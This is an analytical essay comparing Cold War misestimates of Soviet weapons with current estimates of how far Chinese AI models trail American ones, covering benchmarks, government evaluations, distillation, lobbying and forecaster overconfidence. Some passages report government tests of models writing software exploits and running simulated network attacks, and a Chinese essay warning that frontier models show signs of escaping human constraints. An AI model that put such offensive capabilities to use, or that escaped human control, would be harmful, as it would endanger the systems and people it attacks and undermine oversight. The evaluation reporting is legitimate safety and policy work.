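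The sprint also helped a different rival, the Soviet Union, whose spies stole secrets from the American project. Belfield and Ruhl argue that the Soviet Union could not otherwise have built its own bomb so quickly. It tested one in August 1949, earlier than many Americans had expected. In their reply to Wohlstetter, Halperin and Stone list the atomic bomb first among the Soviet advances that the United States had been slow to believe possible.

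American intelligence soon went from underestimating the Soviet Union to overestimating it. In August 1950 a CIA memorandum estimated that the Soviet Union had 25 atomic bombs, but Garthoff notes that it had no stockpile of ready weapons that year. Halperin and Stone thought Americans were typically slow to believe that the Soviet Union could invent a weapon, then too quick to assume that the Soviets could mass-produce it, and finally surprised by how long production continued. This pattern is only a rough guide, since the agencies' early forecasts of when the first Soviet ICBMs would enter service were nearly right.

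### Which way the errors ran

American estimates of Soviet forces were often too high for some weapons and too low for others at the same time. The examples in this table come from Garthoff's history, except for the last row, which comes from an April 1989 CIA review in the volume of documents.

| Date of forecast | Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 | Refuelling aircraft by 1959 | 850 | about 70 |
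| 1954–57 | Medium bombers by 1958 | about 700 | over 1,400 by 1960 |
| 1964 | ICBMs by mid-1970 | 400–700 | 1,371 |
| Late 1960s | Missile-defence launchers | up to 7,000 | no more than 100 |
| 1975 | Share of missiles and bombers replaced by 1985 | over 90% | under 60% |

The first two errors came from mirror-imaging, which means assuming that a rival shares one's own priorities. American planners cared most about weapons that could reach the United States, so they overestimated the number of tanker aircraft for refueling bombers on the way to America and underestimated the number of bombers for targets in Europe and Asia.

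The 1989 review found that every National Intelligence Estimate from 1974 to 1986 had exaggerated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its strategic forces. Of 17 weapon systems that the agencies had expected to enter service since 1970, they predicted ten too early, six accurately and one too late. Analysts had failed to foresee the rapid buildup of the late 1960s and then used it as their guide to future deployment, but the Soviet Union never matched that pace again.

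Garthoff thinks the low forecasts of 1963 to 1968 also contributed to a "second missile gap" scare in the 1970s and early 1980s. According to Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), Americans in the late 1970s often assumed that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy about 90% of their ICBMs by firing as few as 210 of its own. In a summary on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, Podvig concluded that the United States had seriously overestimated the Soviet missiles and that the "window of vulnerability" never existed. An underestimate may make restraint easier for a few years, then harder if officials discover the error and start to assume the worst.

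Whether overestimates or underestimates were the larger problem depends on how one measures them. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72* found that the agencies underestimated Soviet ICBM launchers in the 1960s by about as many as they had overestimated them in the 1950s. But the Soviet force had grown so much that the later error was a far smaller share of it. Wohlstetter's middle forecasts for ICBMs were on average a third too low, while at the height of the missile gap one official forecast was at least 35 times too high.

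The best-known cases are a poor guide to how often alarm is justified. The bomber gap, the missile gap and Iraq's weapons programmes became famous because the alarm was public and later evidence clearly refuted it. When an alarming estimate proves correct, few people remember that it was an estimate, and the low forecasts of the 1960s stayed secret for years. An essay from the Cato Institute maintains that the United States has inflated every threat it came to accept as significant in recent decades. Even if that is true, it leaves out any threat that officials failed to recognise. Belfield and Ruhl's two mistaken sprints show that such mistakes happen, but not what share of sprints were mistaken.

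This makes it risky to correct every estimate in the same direction. An official who had learned from the missile gap to discount alarming forecasts would have made the errors of the 1960s worse. In 1964 even the Air Force, which had given the highest figures during the missile gap, expected 600 to 900 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1970. The actual number was 1,371.

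## How a rival's AI progress is estimated and what stays hidden

American analysts could eventually check their missile forecasts because a launcher is large, stays in one place and shows up in photographs. AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, and assessments of what it can do are often wrong. Chinese companies release many of their best models with open weights, so anyone can download and run them. An American official can therefore test one of these models soon after its release, whereas the CIA in 1960 could not test a Soviet missile. But the official may know nothing about the model the company is training now.

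### Testing released models

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a score, such as several hundred software bugs to repair. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs such tests. According to NIST, its parent agency, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models and assess the state of international competition.

A benchmark measures how well a released model performs a set of tasks under the tester's conditions. The score will be too high if the developer trained the model on the benchmark's questions, or on close imitations of them, because the model will then do better on the test than on similar work elsewhere. It will be too low if the tester runs the model badly. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a special prompt supplied by Z.ai, the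 Beijing company behind it. A refusal can also be mistaken for an inability, so CAISI switched off the outer safeguards on the American models it used for comparison.

### Turning scores into months

Analysts estimate how many months a follower trails the leader by finding when the leader first reached the follower's score. CAISI (2026) did this for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April 2026.

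CAISI first needed a single score for each model. It treated the models as students and the benchmark tasks as exam questions, and assumed that the chance of a model solving a task depends only on the model's ability, θ, and the task's difficulty, δ:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

It then found the model abilities and task difficulties that best fitted the results, giving equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On its scale, a model 400 points ahead of another has ten times the odds of solving any given task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 would solve more than 90% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving.

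CAISI then looked for an older American model with a score near 800. It found GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, so it put the gap at about eight months. But on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose for its own technical report, V4 was about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. The table shows how much the comparison depends on which benchmarks are used.

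| Benchmark | Tasks | DeepSeek V4 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | School competition mathematics | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing real software | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 46% | 63% | 79% |
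| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 32% | 46% | 71% |

An analyst who used only the first two benchmarks would conclude that DeepSeek was at most two months behind. Those two tests are so easy for current models that they leave little room to show a difference. PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles are harder, and because their questions are not public, developers have much less chance to train on them.

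CAISI's figure is better evidence of general ability than DeepSeek's, because CAISI committed to its tests before it saw the results. CAISI's figure still depends on a judgement about which abilities count and how much. An official worried about cyberattacks and one interested in scientific research could reasonably weight the tests differently and get different gaps. The statistical error matters much less than the choice of benchmarks, which changed the estimated gap by six months. CAISI's margin of error for DeepSeek V4 was 28 points either way. If GPT-5 also scored about 800, the best American score had risen by more than 50 points a month since GPT-5's release, so the margin was equivalent to about two weeks of progress.

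Converting a gap in points into months also depends on how fast the leader is improving. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index, on which Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven. The top score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, appeared. Models without this ability improved by six points a year. A seven-point gap therefore equals six months at the faster pace and 14 months at the slower one. If the leader speeds up, the gap in months shrinks even when the follower stays the same number of points behind.

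Two methods can give different estimates of a lag even when they use the same index. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, Epoch, 2026) found an average gap of eight points between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones since January 2026. At 14 points a year, that gap would be a lag of nearly seven months, but matching the models by date gave four months. The estimates can differ because the leading score rises in jumps, and soon after a large jump the follower can be many points behind a model that is only weeks old.

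### Chips, papers and intelligence

Counting chips and data centres measures the computing power a country could use to train and run AI, but reveals little about how well its developers use it. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train, less than a fifth of its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4 of 2023. Yet R1 scored 139 on the index and GPT-4 about 126, so anyone who had judged R1 by its computing power would have badly underrated it. Judging by computing power can also overrate a model. By Epoch's more speculative estimates, xAI's Grok 4 used over seven times as much as GPT-5 and scored slightly lower.

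The chip count may be wrong. On a podcast from Stanford University's Freeman Spogli Institute, *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, the host, Colin Kahl, said that Chinese developers had trained some models on smuggled Nvidia chips, and mentioned reports that they rented computing power in countries such as Malaysia. An analyst who counts only legal chips inside China will miss both. Assuming that every chip is available for training makes the estimate too high, because companies also need chips to answer users' requests. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, said on the podcast that the makers of GLM-5.2 and the newer Kimi K3 were already struggling to meet demand.

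Papers and technical reports describe a model's size, its training methods and its developer's own test results. Epoch can label its computing estimate for R1 "confident" mainly because of such publications, while for Anthropic's recent models it gives only "unknown". An analyst in Beijing who relies on published material can therefore learn less about American models than one in Washington can about Chinese models. Developers also choose what to publish. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.2's coding ability lay between those of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. A reader who trusts such reports will tend to overrate the company, but may underrate it if it withholds its best methods.

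Only intelligence collection, through intercepted messages, stolen files or people inside a laboratory, can reveal models and plans that a company has not announced. Such intelligence can lead to an overestimate if a source repeats a boast or analysts mistake a plan for an achievement, and to an underestimate if the agencies have no source in the right laboratory. The public sees only the agencies' conclusions. The Cipher Brief (2026) reported that the American agencies' annual threat assessment of March 2026 called China the "most capable competitor" in AI and said that it aimed to displace the United States as the leader by 2030. Those statements do not indicate how far China is behind the United States.

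### The Chinese releases since January 2025

Some experts put the US lead over China in AI at three years or more in October 2022, when the United States first restricted exports of advanced chips to China, according to Chow's *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (2026). DeepSeek's R1 showed that the lead was no longer that long. It upset stock markets around the world because it was cheaper than similar American models and came close to them in ability, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). On Epoch's index, it scored above OpenAI's o1-mini, then four months old, and below o1, then one month old.

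DeepSeek fell back during 2025, although extending that trend would have predicted that China would draw level that year. Its V3.2 model of December 2025 scored about the same as a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from the end of March, eight months earlier. R1 was good evidence that the old estimate of three years was wrong, but it was a poor basis for predicting how fast the gap would close after that.

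The same thing happened on a smaller scale in the summer of 2026. On 16 July Moonshot AI, another Beijing company, announced Kimi K3. It beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI in front-end coding tests run by Arena, which ranks models by asking people which answers they prefer, as reported in Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, by the count of scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. Chow wrote that the American lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. (Chow's newspaper belongs to Alibaba, which had just announced a strong model of its own.)

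A week later, *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American government testers UK AISI and CAISI, reported less flattering results. The testers gave the model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser and asked it to write programs that exploited them. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target, while the strongest American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 finished one of ten attempts and reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. The testers warned that their overall cyber score for K3 was more uncertain than usual because it came from a single benchmark.

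By mid-September K3 had also dropped from third to ninth in the overall ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, because American companies had released newer models. The gap between American and Chinese models is usually smallest on the day of a strong Chinese release and largest just after an American one. New releases also prompt people to write about the gap, so readers most often see it at one extreme or the other.

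Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model could build complete cyberattack programs without human help. Anthropic had announced the first model with this ability, Claude Mythos Preview, in April. Measured by public announcements, Anthropic's lead in this one skill was therefore about four months.

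### The estimates compared

Most recent estimates put the gap at three to nine months, but they do not all measure the same thing. Besides the sources above, the table includes the newsletter Interconnects, which revised its view after Kimi K3, and *Red Lines*, a 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, that appeared in Chinese on the site Huxiu (虎嗅网). It also includes Z.ai's description of GLM-5.3, reported in Xu's *China's Z.AI Unveils GLM-5.3*, and a figure from China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

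| Date | Author | Method | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 onwards | Epoch AI | Matching index scores by date | 7 months on average (4–14) |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek, in The Cipher Brief | Own statement about V4 | 3–6 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | Tests of DeepSeek V4 | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Edwards and Emberson | Open-weight against closed models | 4 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | Tests of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months; 4 in cyber |
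| July 2026 | Interconnects | Judgement after Kimi K3 | Perhaps 3–5 months |
| Summer 2026 | Anthropic, in Freeman Spogli Institute | Company's judgement | 6–9 months |
| Summer 2026 | OpenAI, in Freeman Spogli Institute | Official's best guess | About 6 months |
| August 2026 | Z.ai, in Xu | Own statement about GLM-5.3 | "Approaching" Claude Fable 5 in coding |
| 2026 | CNAS, in Huxiu | Think-tank assessment | 3–12 months |
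| October 2026 | China Daily | Difference in performance | About 3% |

The CAISI figures for GLM-5.2 come from comparing release dates. Z.ai released the model in June 2026, and CAISI found it similar overall to an American model from December and similar in cyber ability to one from February.

A percentage cannot be compared directly with a number of months, so the 3% figure may not mean near-equality. DeepSeek V4 scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100% on one mathematics test in CAISI's evaluation, but the two models were 34 percentage points apart on PortBench.

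DeepSeek's admission that it trailed is more persuasive than a claim of equality would have been, since a company seldom gains by saying it is behind. Anthropic and OpenAI know about their own unreleased models, which outsiders do not, but they compete with the Chinese companies and use these figures in policy arguments. CAISI sells no products, but it answers to an administration that has its own views on China. In August 2026, Representative Ro Khanna wrote to the Commerce Department, citing public reports that CAISI had been prevented from publishing some of its assessments and asking for an explanation (Khanna, 2026). CAISI did publish its assessment of GLM-5.3 the following month.

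### What released models do not reveal

Nearly all these estimates use release dates, but a laboratory may finish a model long before the public sees it. If both sides keep finished models private for a time, the true gap is:

true gap = public gap + leader's delay − follower's delay

Suppose the gap between public releases is six months. If the American company kept its model private for three months before release and the Chinese company for one, the true gap is eight months. If the Chinese company instead waited five months, the true gap is four. A forum comment from the spring of 2026, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, put the gap at under two months by public releases, but at about six after allowing for Mythos, which the commenter believed Anthropic already had in February.

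Chinese companies have private models too. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that the actual gap could therefore be "smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest". Tests of released models put a minimum on what a rival can do, but they can't rule out a much better private model, so a worst-case planner can still assume the rival has one. Restraint could add to this uncertainty, because if companies agreed to release fewer models, analysts would lose their best evidence.

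Copying is harder to account for. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one, and American companies accuse Chinese developers of doing this without permission. Chhabra thought that without it the American lead would be about 18 months instead of six to nine. A November 2026 report by the Republican chairmen of two House committees similarly concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, agreed that copying helps but thought that China's researchers would have very capable models without it. Nobody has tested how Chinese developers would do without copying, and each American company can see only the copying on its own platform.

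The risk a leader takes by pausing depends partly on whether its follower relies on distillation, training on the leader's answers. A follower that does would have less to learn from during a pause and might slow down as well, while one with strong methods of its own could use the pause to overtake. Both could have identical benchmark scores today, though uneven scores may help to tell them apart. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a reason for K3's weak results in cyberattacks. American companies try to block requests for help with attacks, and a model that learns from another's answers would learn least where the other refuses to answer.

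A country can also fake its AI capabilities. The engineer Mary Cummings argued in *The AI That Wasn't There* (2020) that a country's reputation for powerful AI can matter even if the AI does not exist. A government could stage a demonstration with hidden human operators, much as the Soviet Union may have flown the same bombers past the reviewing stand more than once. Open weights make this trick difficult. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 on servers it controlled, so nobody in China could have helped the models during the test. CAISI cannot use this method to check claims about a secret military system, or to tell whether a company is withholding a better model than the one it released.

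A lead in AI models may not give a country a military lead. The Cipher Brief argues that a few months' advantage matters little to armed forces that need years to put a new model to use. Aaron Estes, a former American defence official, told the publication that once models are good enough, the advantage goes to the side that deploys them faster and connects them to its data and command systems. The CNAS report judged that Chinese models could already support intelligence analysis and operational planning, but that their energy use and slow responses had kept the military from using them widely. In the United States, a contract dispute led the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, so American forces would not automatically benefit from even a clear American lead. Benchmark scores can therefore understate or overstate the military strength of the country that is behind, since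 it may deploy its models faster than its rival or not use them at all.

The comparison with missiles is least reassuring for new methods. Building 500 Soviet missiles would have taken a workforce that was hard to hide, but a better way of training AI may need only a small team and an existing data centre. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and improved it by greatly extending the later stages of training. Satellite photographs of its data centres might have shown no change. Computing power still sets some limits, as Chhabra pointed out: "You can steal the recipe, but you still need a kitchen." Analysts can count a rival's chips to estimate how many large models it could train and how many users it could serve, but they can't tell from the count whether its researchers have found a method that makes the next model much better than the last.

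## Why alarming estimates spread and how estimating can be improved

Most people who act on an estimate of a rival's AI never see the analysis behind it. They hear a number or a phrase from an official, a company or a newspaper, usually without the range or the caveats. During the missile gap debate, the military service with the most to gain gave the highest figures, and politicians repeated estimates of what the Soviet Union could build as if they were firm predictions of what it would build. Eisenhower could not answer them with his best evidence because it came from secret U-2 flights.

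Alarming estimates can spread without anyone being dishonest. In *Threat Inflation and the Chinese Military*, Swaine (2022) reviewed research on how people judge threats and found that, on balance, they detect too many rather than too few. Experts overrate the chance of war because they can easily picture the steps that lead to it, and they think less about threats that came to nothing. National leaders tend to believe hawkish advisers over dovish ones, and may exaggerate a danger even when their agencies have described it fairly accurately. Swaine, whose think tank argues for military restraint, acknowledged that these findings do not prove any particular view of China wrong. The low American forecasts of the 1960s show that other pressures can outweigh the tendency to overestimate threats.

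The habit of looking for "gaps" adds to the alarm. In RAND's *Beyond the 'Mine Shaft Gap'* (2023), Christopher Mouton lists the gaps with China that worry Americans, including hypersonic missiles, AI, cobalt and "agility". A country can be behind in several of these and still be ahead in the areas that matter, so Mouton wants officials to decide which gaps affect national security before they respond.

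### Companies that gain from a race

In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials about an "AGI Manhattan Project" in China, and said keeping up would take billions of dollars in government money. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that at least matches people at nearly all mental tasks.) One official later concluded that the story was just a sales pitch. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts this episode, citing the *New Yorker*, along with many others.

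Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate in 2018 that restricting facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, which won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models before release. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on the Trump administration's AI plan, and used the rivalry to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

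Companies also use the rivalry with China to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic cites the danger of a Chinese lead when it asks for tighter controls on chip exports, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. A company's statements about China are therefore better evidence of what the company wants than of what China is doing.

Transformer documents the lobbying better than its effects. For example, the Pentagon's request for AI money more than doubled between 2021 and 2024, but the Secretary of Defense had been warning about Chinese AI since 2019, so the companies may have been lobbying officials who already agreed with them. Transformer also discloses that its main funder has close links with Anthropic and funded research groups that appear to have influenced the Biden administration's chip controls.

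Politicians often give no estimate. In June 2026 Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called America the "superhero" and China the "supervillain" of AI, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest*. Two days earlier Bessent had said the "biggest risk" of AI was China getting ahead. An official who calls an outcome the biggest risk may mean that it is likely, or only that it would be terrible, but listeners can easily take it to mean both.

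### The 2024 call for a Manhattan Project

The US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, formally proposed that the US race for AGI. Its *2024 Report to Congress* urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The government would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon would give AI equipment its "DX" rating, which puts an order ahead of others. The proposal was listed first among ten key recommendations, and all 12 commissioners voted for the report.

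The commission's own evidence mostly showed the United States ahead. The USCC's chapter on AI, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), reported that America led in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models. Chinese manufacturers were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips. More than a dozen industry insiders and engineers had put Chinese generative AI at least a year behind, and Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, had said at least two years. But the chapter also reported that by June 2024 some analysts thought the best Chinese models had matched GPT-4 on certain measures.

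When the report came out, commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Garrison Lovely looked for evidence of this in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. The 793-page report mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always in the recommendation that the United States should race to build it. The Chinese government's 2017 AI plan did aim to lead the world by 2030, but Lovely pointed out that its target for the size of the industry was only slightly above what market forecasters now expect. Lovely also found technical errors in the report. The commission called OpenAI a model, and it defined AGI both as AI that is as good as humans and as AI that surpasses the sharpest humans, so it was unclear what the programme was supposed to build.

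The slips suggest that the commissioners lacked the knowledge their task required, but they are not evidence about what China was doing. Lovely's comparison with the missile gap is also only partly apt. The missile estimates exaggerated Soviet forces, while the commission failed to support a claim about Chinese intentions and did not exaggerate the capabilities of Chinese models.

The commission might have had secret grounds for that claim, since it received classified briefings and could report what it learned in a classified annex. But Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the programme, gave a different reason in an interview with Axios (2025). He had told his colleagues to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to rely on the intelligence agencies to warn them. Kuiken was proposing a way to act without knowing what China was doing, whereas Helberg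 made a claim about what it was doing, which Reuters printed unchallenged. Anyone who read only the Reuters story would have taken the race for an established fact.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern relayed a report from Steve Hsu, a China hawk who had long praised Chinese science. Hsu met investors, researchers and officials in Shanghai and Beijing and found no interest in an AI arms race, because people there expected to catch up cheaply a few years later. Gwern thought the United States could easily win a race in which China was not competing, but that winning would prompt China to start racing. Gwern also asked what the United States would do with a year's lead. Hsu's report is one traveller's account, though he was inclined to think highly of China's prospects.

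### What the hawks got right

Later events partly supported Kuiken's view. DeepSeek released R1 two months after the report, and anyone who had relied on the commission's estimate of a one- or two-year gap had reason to be surprised. By 2026 most estimates of the gap were in months. Randall Schriver, the commission's vice chair, told Axios that he worried less about weak regulation than about Americans being "asleep at the switch as China surged ahead". American officials had made that kind of mistake in the 1960s, when they underestimated the Soviet missile buildup.

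People who benefit from alarm can also be right. Thomas Lanphier worked for a missile manufacturer and wanted higher estimates of Soviet missile tests, yet he correctly saw that the CIA's figures were inconsistent. Altman wanted government money in 2017, and Chinese competition did arrive, though years later and from companies rather than a secret state project.

Chinese companies have since become much more open about their ambitions. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "a very plain idea". The government has said less. In its five-year plan of March 2026, it promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but its main plan for the use of AI in the economy does not mention AGI, and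 Transformer found no concerted move to bring the country's computing power under central control. There is now good evidence that some Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, but still little evidence that the Chinese state is racing to do so.

Americans who assume that China must be racing to build AGI are mirror-imaging, as their predecessors did when they expected Soviet bombers to develop in the same order as American ones. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argues that Chinese leaders ask what AI can do for their economic, political and social goals over the next five years. China's top planning agency has compared AI with the steam engine and electricity. Mirror-imaging can also lead to complacency. An analyst who expects a Chinese AGI effort to look like the Manhattan Project might overlook one run by competing private companies.

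In March 2026 the commission described a different threat. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026) said that China's advantage lay in open models and in data from its factories, and warned that limits on training chips might not prevent it. The revision may be sensible, but a lead in factory data is not a reason to race to AGI. A government that responds to each new warning without reconsidering the last will end up with programmes it does not need.

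### How American aims look from Beijing

On 16 November 2026 the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal published an essay under the name Qing Yuan, *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance* (*Qiushi*, 2026). It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop unintended goals and even threaten human survival. It did not call for slowing down. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called its language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet, but some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

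The essay also complained that unnamed "individual countries" treat AI as a security matter and a tool of power, repeatedly impose export controls, and bypass the United Nations in favour of small clubs. It said that trust between the great powers keeps falling as a result, which holds back cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment. A shorter piece on *Qiushi*'s website eleven days later repeated the warning about human survival but left out the complaint.

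Much of the complaint rests on things the United States has openly said and done. The first line of the Trump administration's AI plan declares that the country is in a race for "global dominance", and Washington has repeatedly tightened its chip controls. A Chinese official who thinks the United States wants to stay ahead is taking it at its word. The further belief that it wants to stop China's development altogether has less support. The administration still licenses some Nvidia chips for China, and David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, preferred that Chinese AI run on American chips. The commission that made the Manhattan Project proposal advises Congress and cannot set American policy. Even so, an analyst in Beijing could quote that proposal just as Americans quote Alibaba's roadmap to superintelligence.

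Some Chinese writers notice these divisions. In *From Technological Change to Global Governance* (2026), the commentator Zhou Li wrote that Washington treats AI as a national security tool, but took the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as a sign of deep contradictions within the American government. Zhou wrote less about the weaknesses of Chinese models, saying that the gap with the United States keeps narrowing and listing tests in which Chinese models had come first or close to it. One was Kimi K3's fourth place in the Artificial Analysis ranking, although K3 had dropped to ninth by the time the essay appeared in late September. An American hawk could raise alarm by quoting such expressions of national pride as Chinese claims that the US lead is nearly gone.

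American rhetoric may also weaken the people in China who want restraint. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the New America think tank, was in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its plan in July 2025. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said the plan's opening line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is one anecdote, but Swaine had warned three years earlier that exaggerating the Chinese threat would undermine Chinese moderates.

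### How sure officials are

Governments can improve the estimates that their own officials make and read, even though they cannot stop companies and politicians from exaggerating. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) measured how well such officials judge uncertainty. He surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilians from more than 40 NATO allies and partners, who were studying at four defence colleges in Canada, Europe and the United States. In each survey, they estimated how likely each of 30 to 40 statements about world affairs was to be true. Some statements concerned the present, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and others were forecasts.

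The officials were far too confident. Statements they gave a 90% chance were true only 57% of the time, and statements they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. When they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Answering in words instead of numbers did not help, since 32% of the statements they called "almost certain" were false.

Friedman used the Brier score, a standard measure of the accuracy of probabilities:

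score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the official gave, and o is 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false. Lower scores are better, and anyone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. An official who says 90% and is right 57% of the time averages about 0.35, but could get about 0.245 by saying 57%. The average in the study was 0.280, and 68% of the officials would have done better by answering 50% to everything. The statements they rated as more likely were more often true, but their excess certainty cancelled out the benefit of this knowledge.

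They were also too ready to agree with whatever statement they saw. Friedman asked some of them for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two averages should have added up to 100%, but across 280 questions of this kind, they added up to 110%.

Friedman suggests that this bias contributes to threat inflation, but its effect on AI estimates would depend on the question asked. Officials asked for the chance that China is within three months of the United States would tend to overestimate it. They would also tend to overestimate the chance that China is more than a year behind if asked about that instead, which would reassure them. Asking them to divide 100% among all the possible gaps would help to prevent both errors.

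Officials made more accurate estimates after spending about two minutes reading how overconfident earlier participants had been. Friedman showed this material to a random group, whose average score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the rest (lower is better). Answering 50% every time would still have scored better. Each official took only one survey, so it is unknown how long the improvement lasts.

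The survey captured quick judgements rather than forecasts that analysts had weeks to prepare. Earlier studies of written intelligence forecasts had more mixed results. David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found them too cautious, while Nicholas Miller found that American estimates of nuclear proliferation were overconfident at first and later improved. Professional analysts may therefore express about the right amount of doubt, or even too much, and still have readers who treat probable judgements as certain.

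### Writing, scoring and challenging estimates

Better wording could prevent some of that damage. An AI estimate could give both the most likely gap and the chance that a hidden model has closed it, as Roger Hilsman proposed stating both the probable and the possible in estimates of Soviet missiles. A politician could still quote only the alarming possibility, but a colleague could then cite the most likely gap from the same estimate.

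Scoring old forecasts would show which analysts deserve attention, and forecasts about AI are well suited to scoring. The missile forecasts took years to check, whereas a prediction that a Chinese model will match a given American model's score by March can be checked within months. Scoring works less well for forecasts about intentions or secret models, because the truth may never come out.

In its *Gaps Analysis 2025 Report* (2025), the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American advocacy group, proposes an office to regularly compare American and rival technology. Such an office could compare like with like, which officials failed to do during the missile gap. Its value would depend on its independence, because an office that exists to study competition with China has little reason to report that the competition has eased.

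Dissent helps protect readers from a wrong estimate only if they can see it and judge the dissenters' expertise. In 2002 American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq was buying aluminium tubes for centrifuges to enrich uranium, but the tubes were for conventional rockets. The Energy Department's experts, who knew centrifuges best, had disagreed, and the classified estimate recorded their view. The public version said only that "some" specialists thought otherwise.

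A government can also appoint a second team to challenge the first. In 1976 the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, let three panels of outside experts see the agency's secret evidence on Soviet forces and write competing assessments. The best-known panel, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, examined Soviet aims and wrote what became known as the Team B report. The panel was right that CIA analysts had sometimes assumed Soviet leaders thought like Americans, and that they had underestimated the growth of the Soviet missile force in the 1960s.

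But the organisers had picked members known to take a darker view of the Soviet Union than the agencies did, and the panel made errors of its own. It expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 of its new Backfire bombers by early 1984, about twice the real number. It found no evidence that Soviet forces could detect submarines without using sound, but suggested that they might have deployed a system for doing so anyway. Garthoff, in his history of the CIA's work, judged that nearly all the panel's criticisms had proved wrong and that its corrections always made the threat look larger.

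Bush's experiment tested only whether the agencies were underrating the Soviet Union. A third team could have argued that they were overrating it. That team would have been right on one important point, because the agencies were already exaggerating how fast Soviet strategic forces would modernise, and they continued to do so for another decade.

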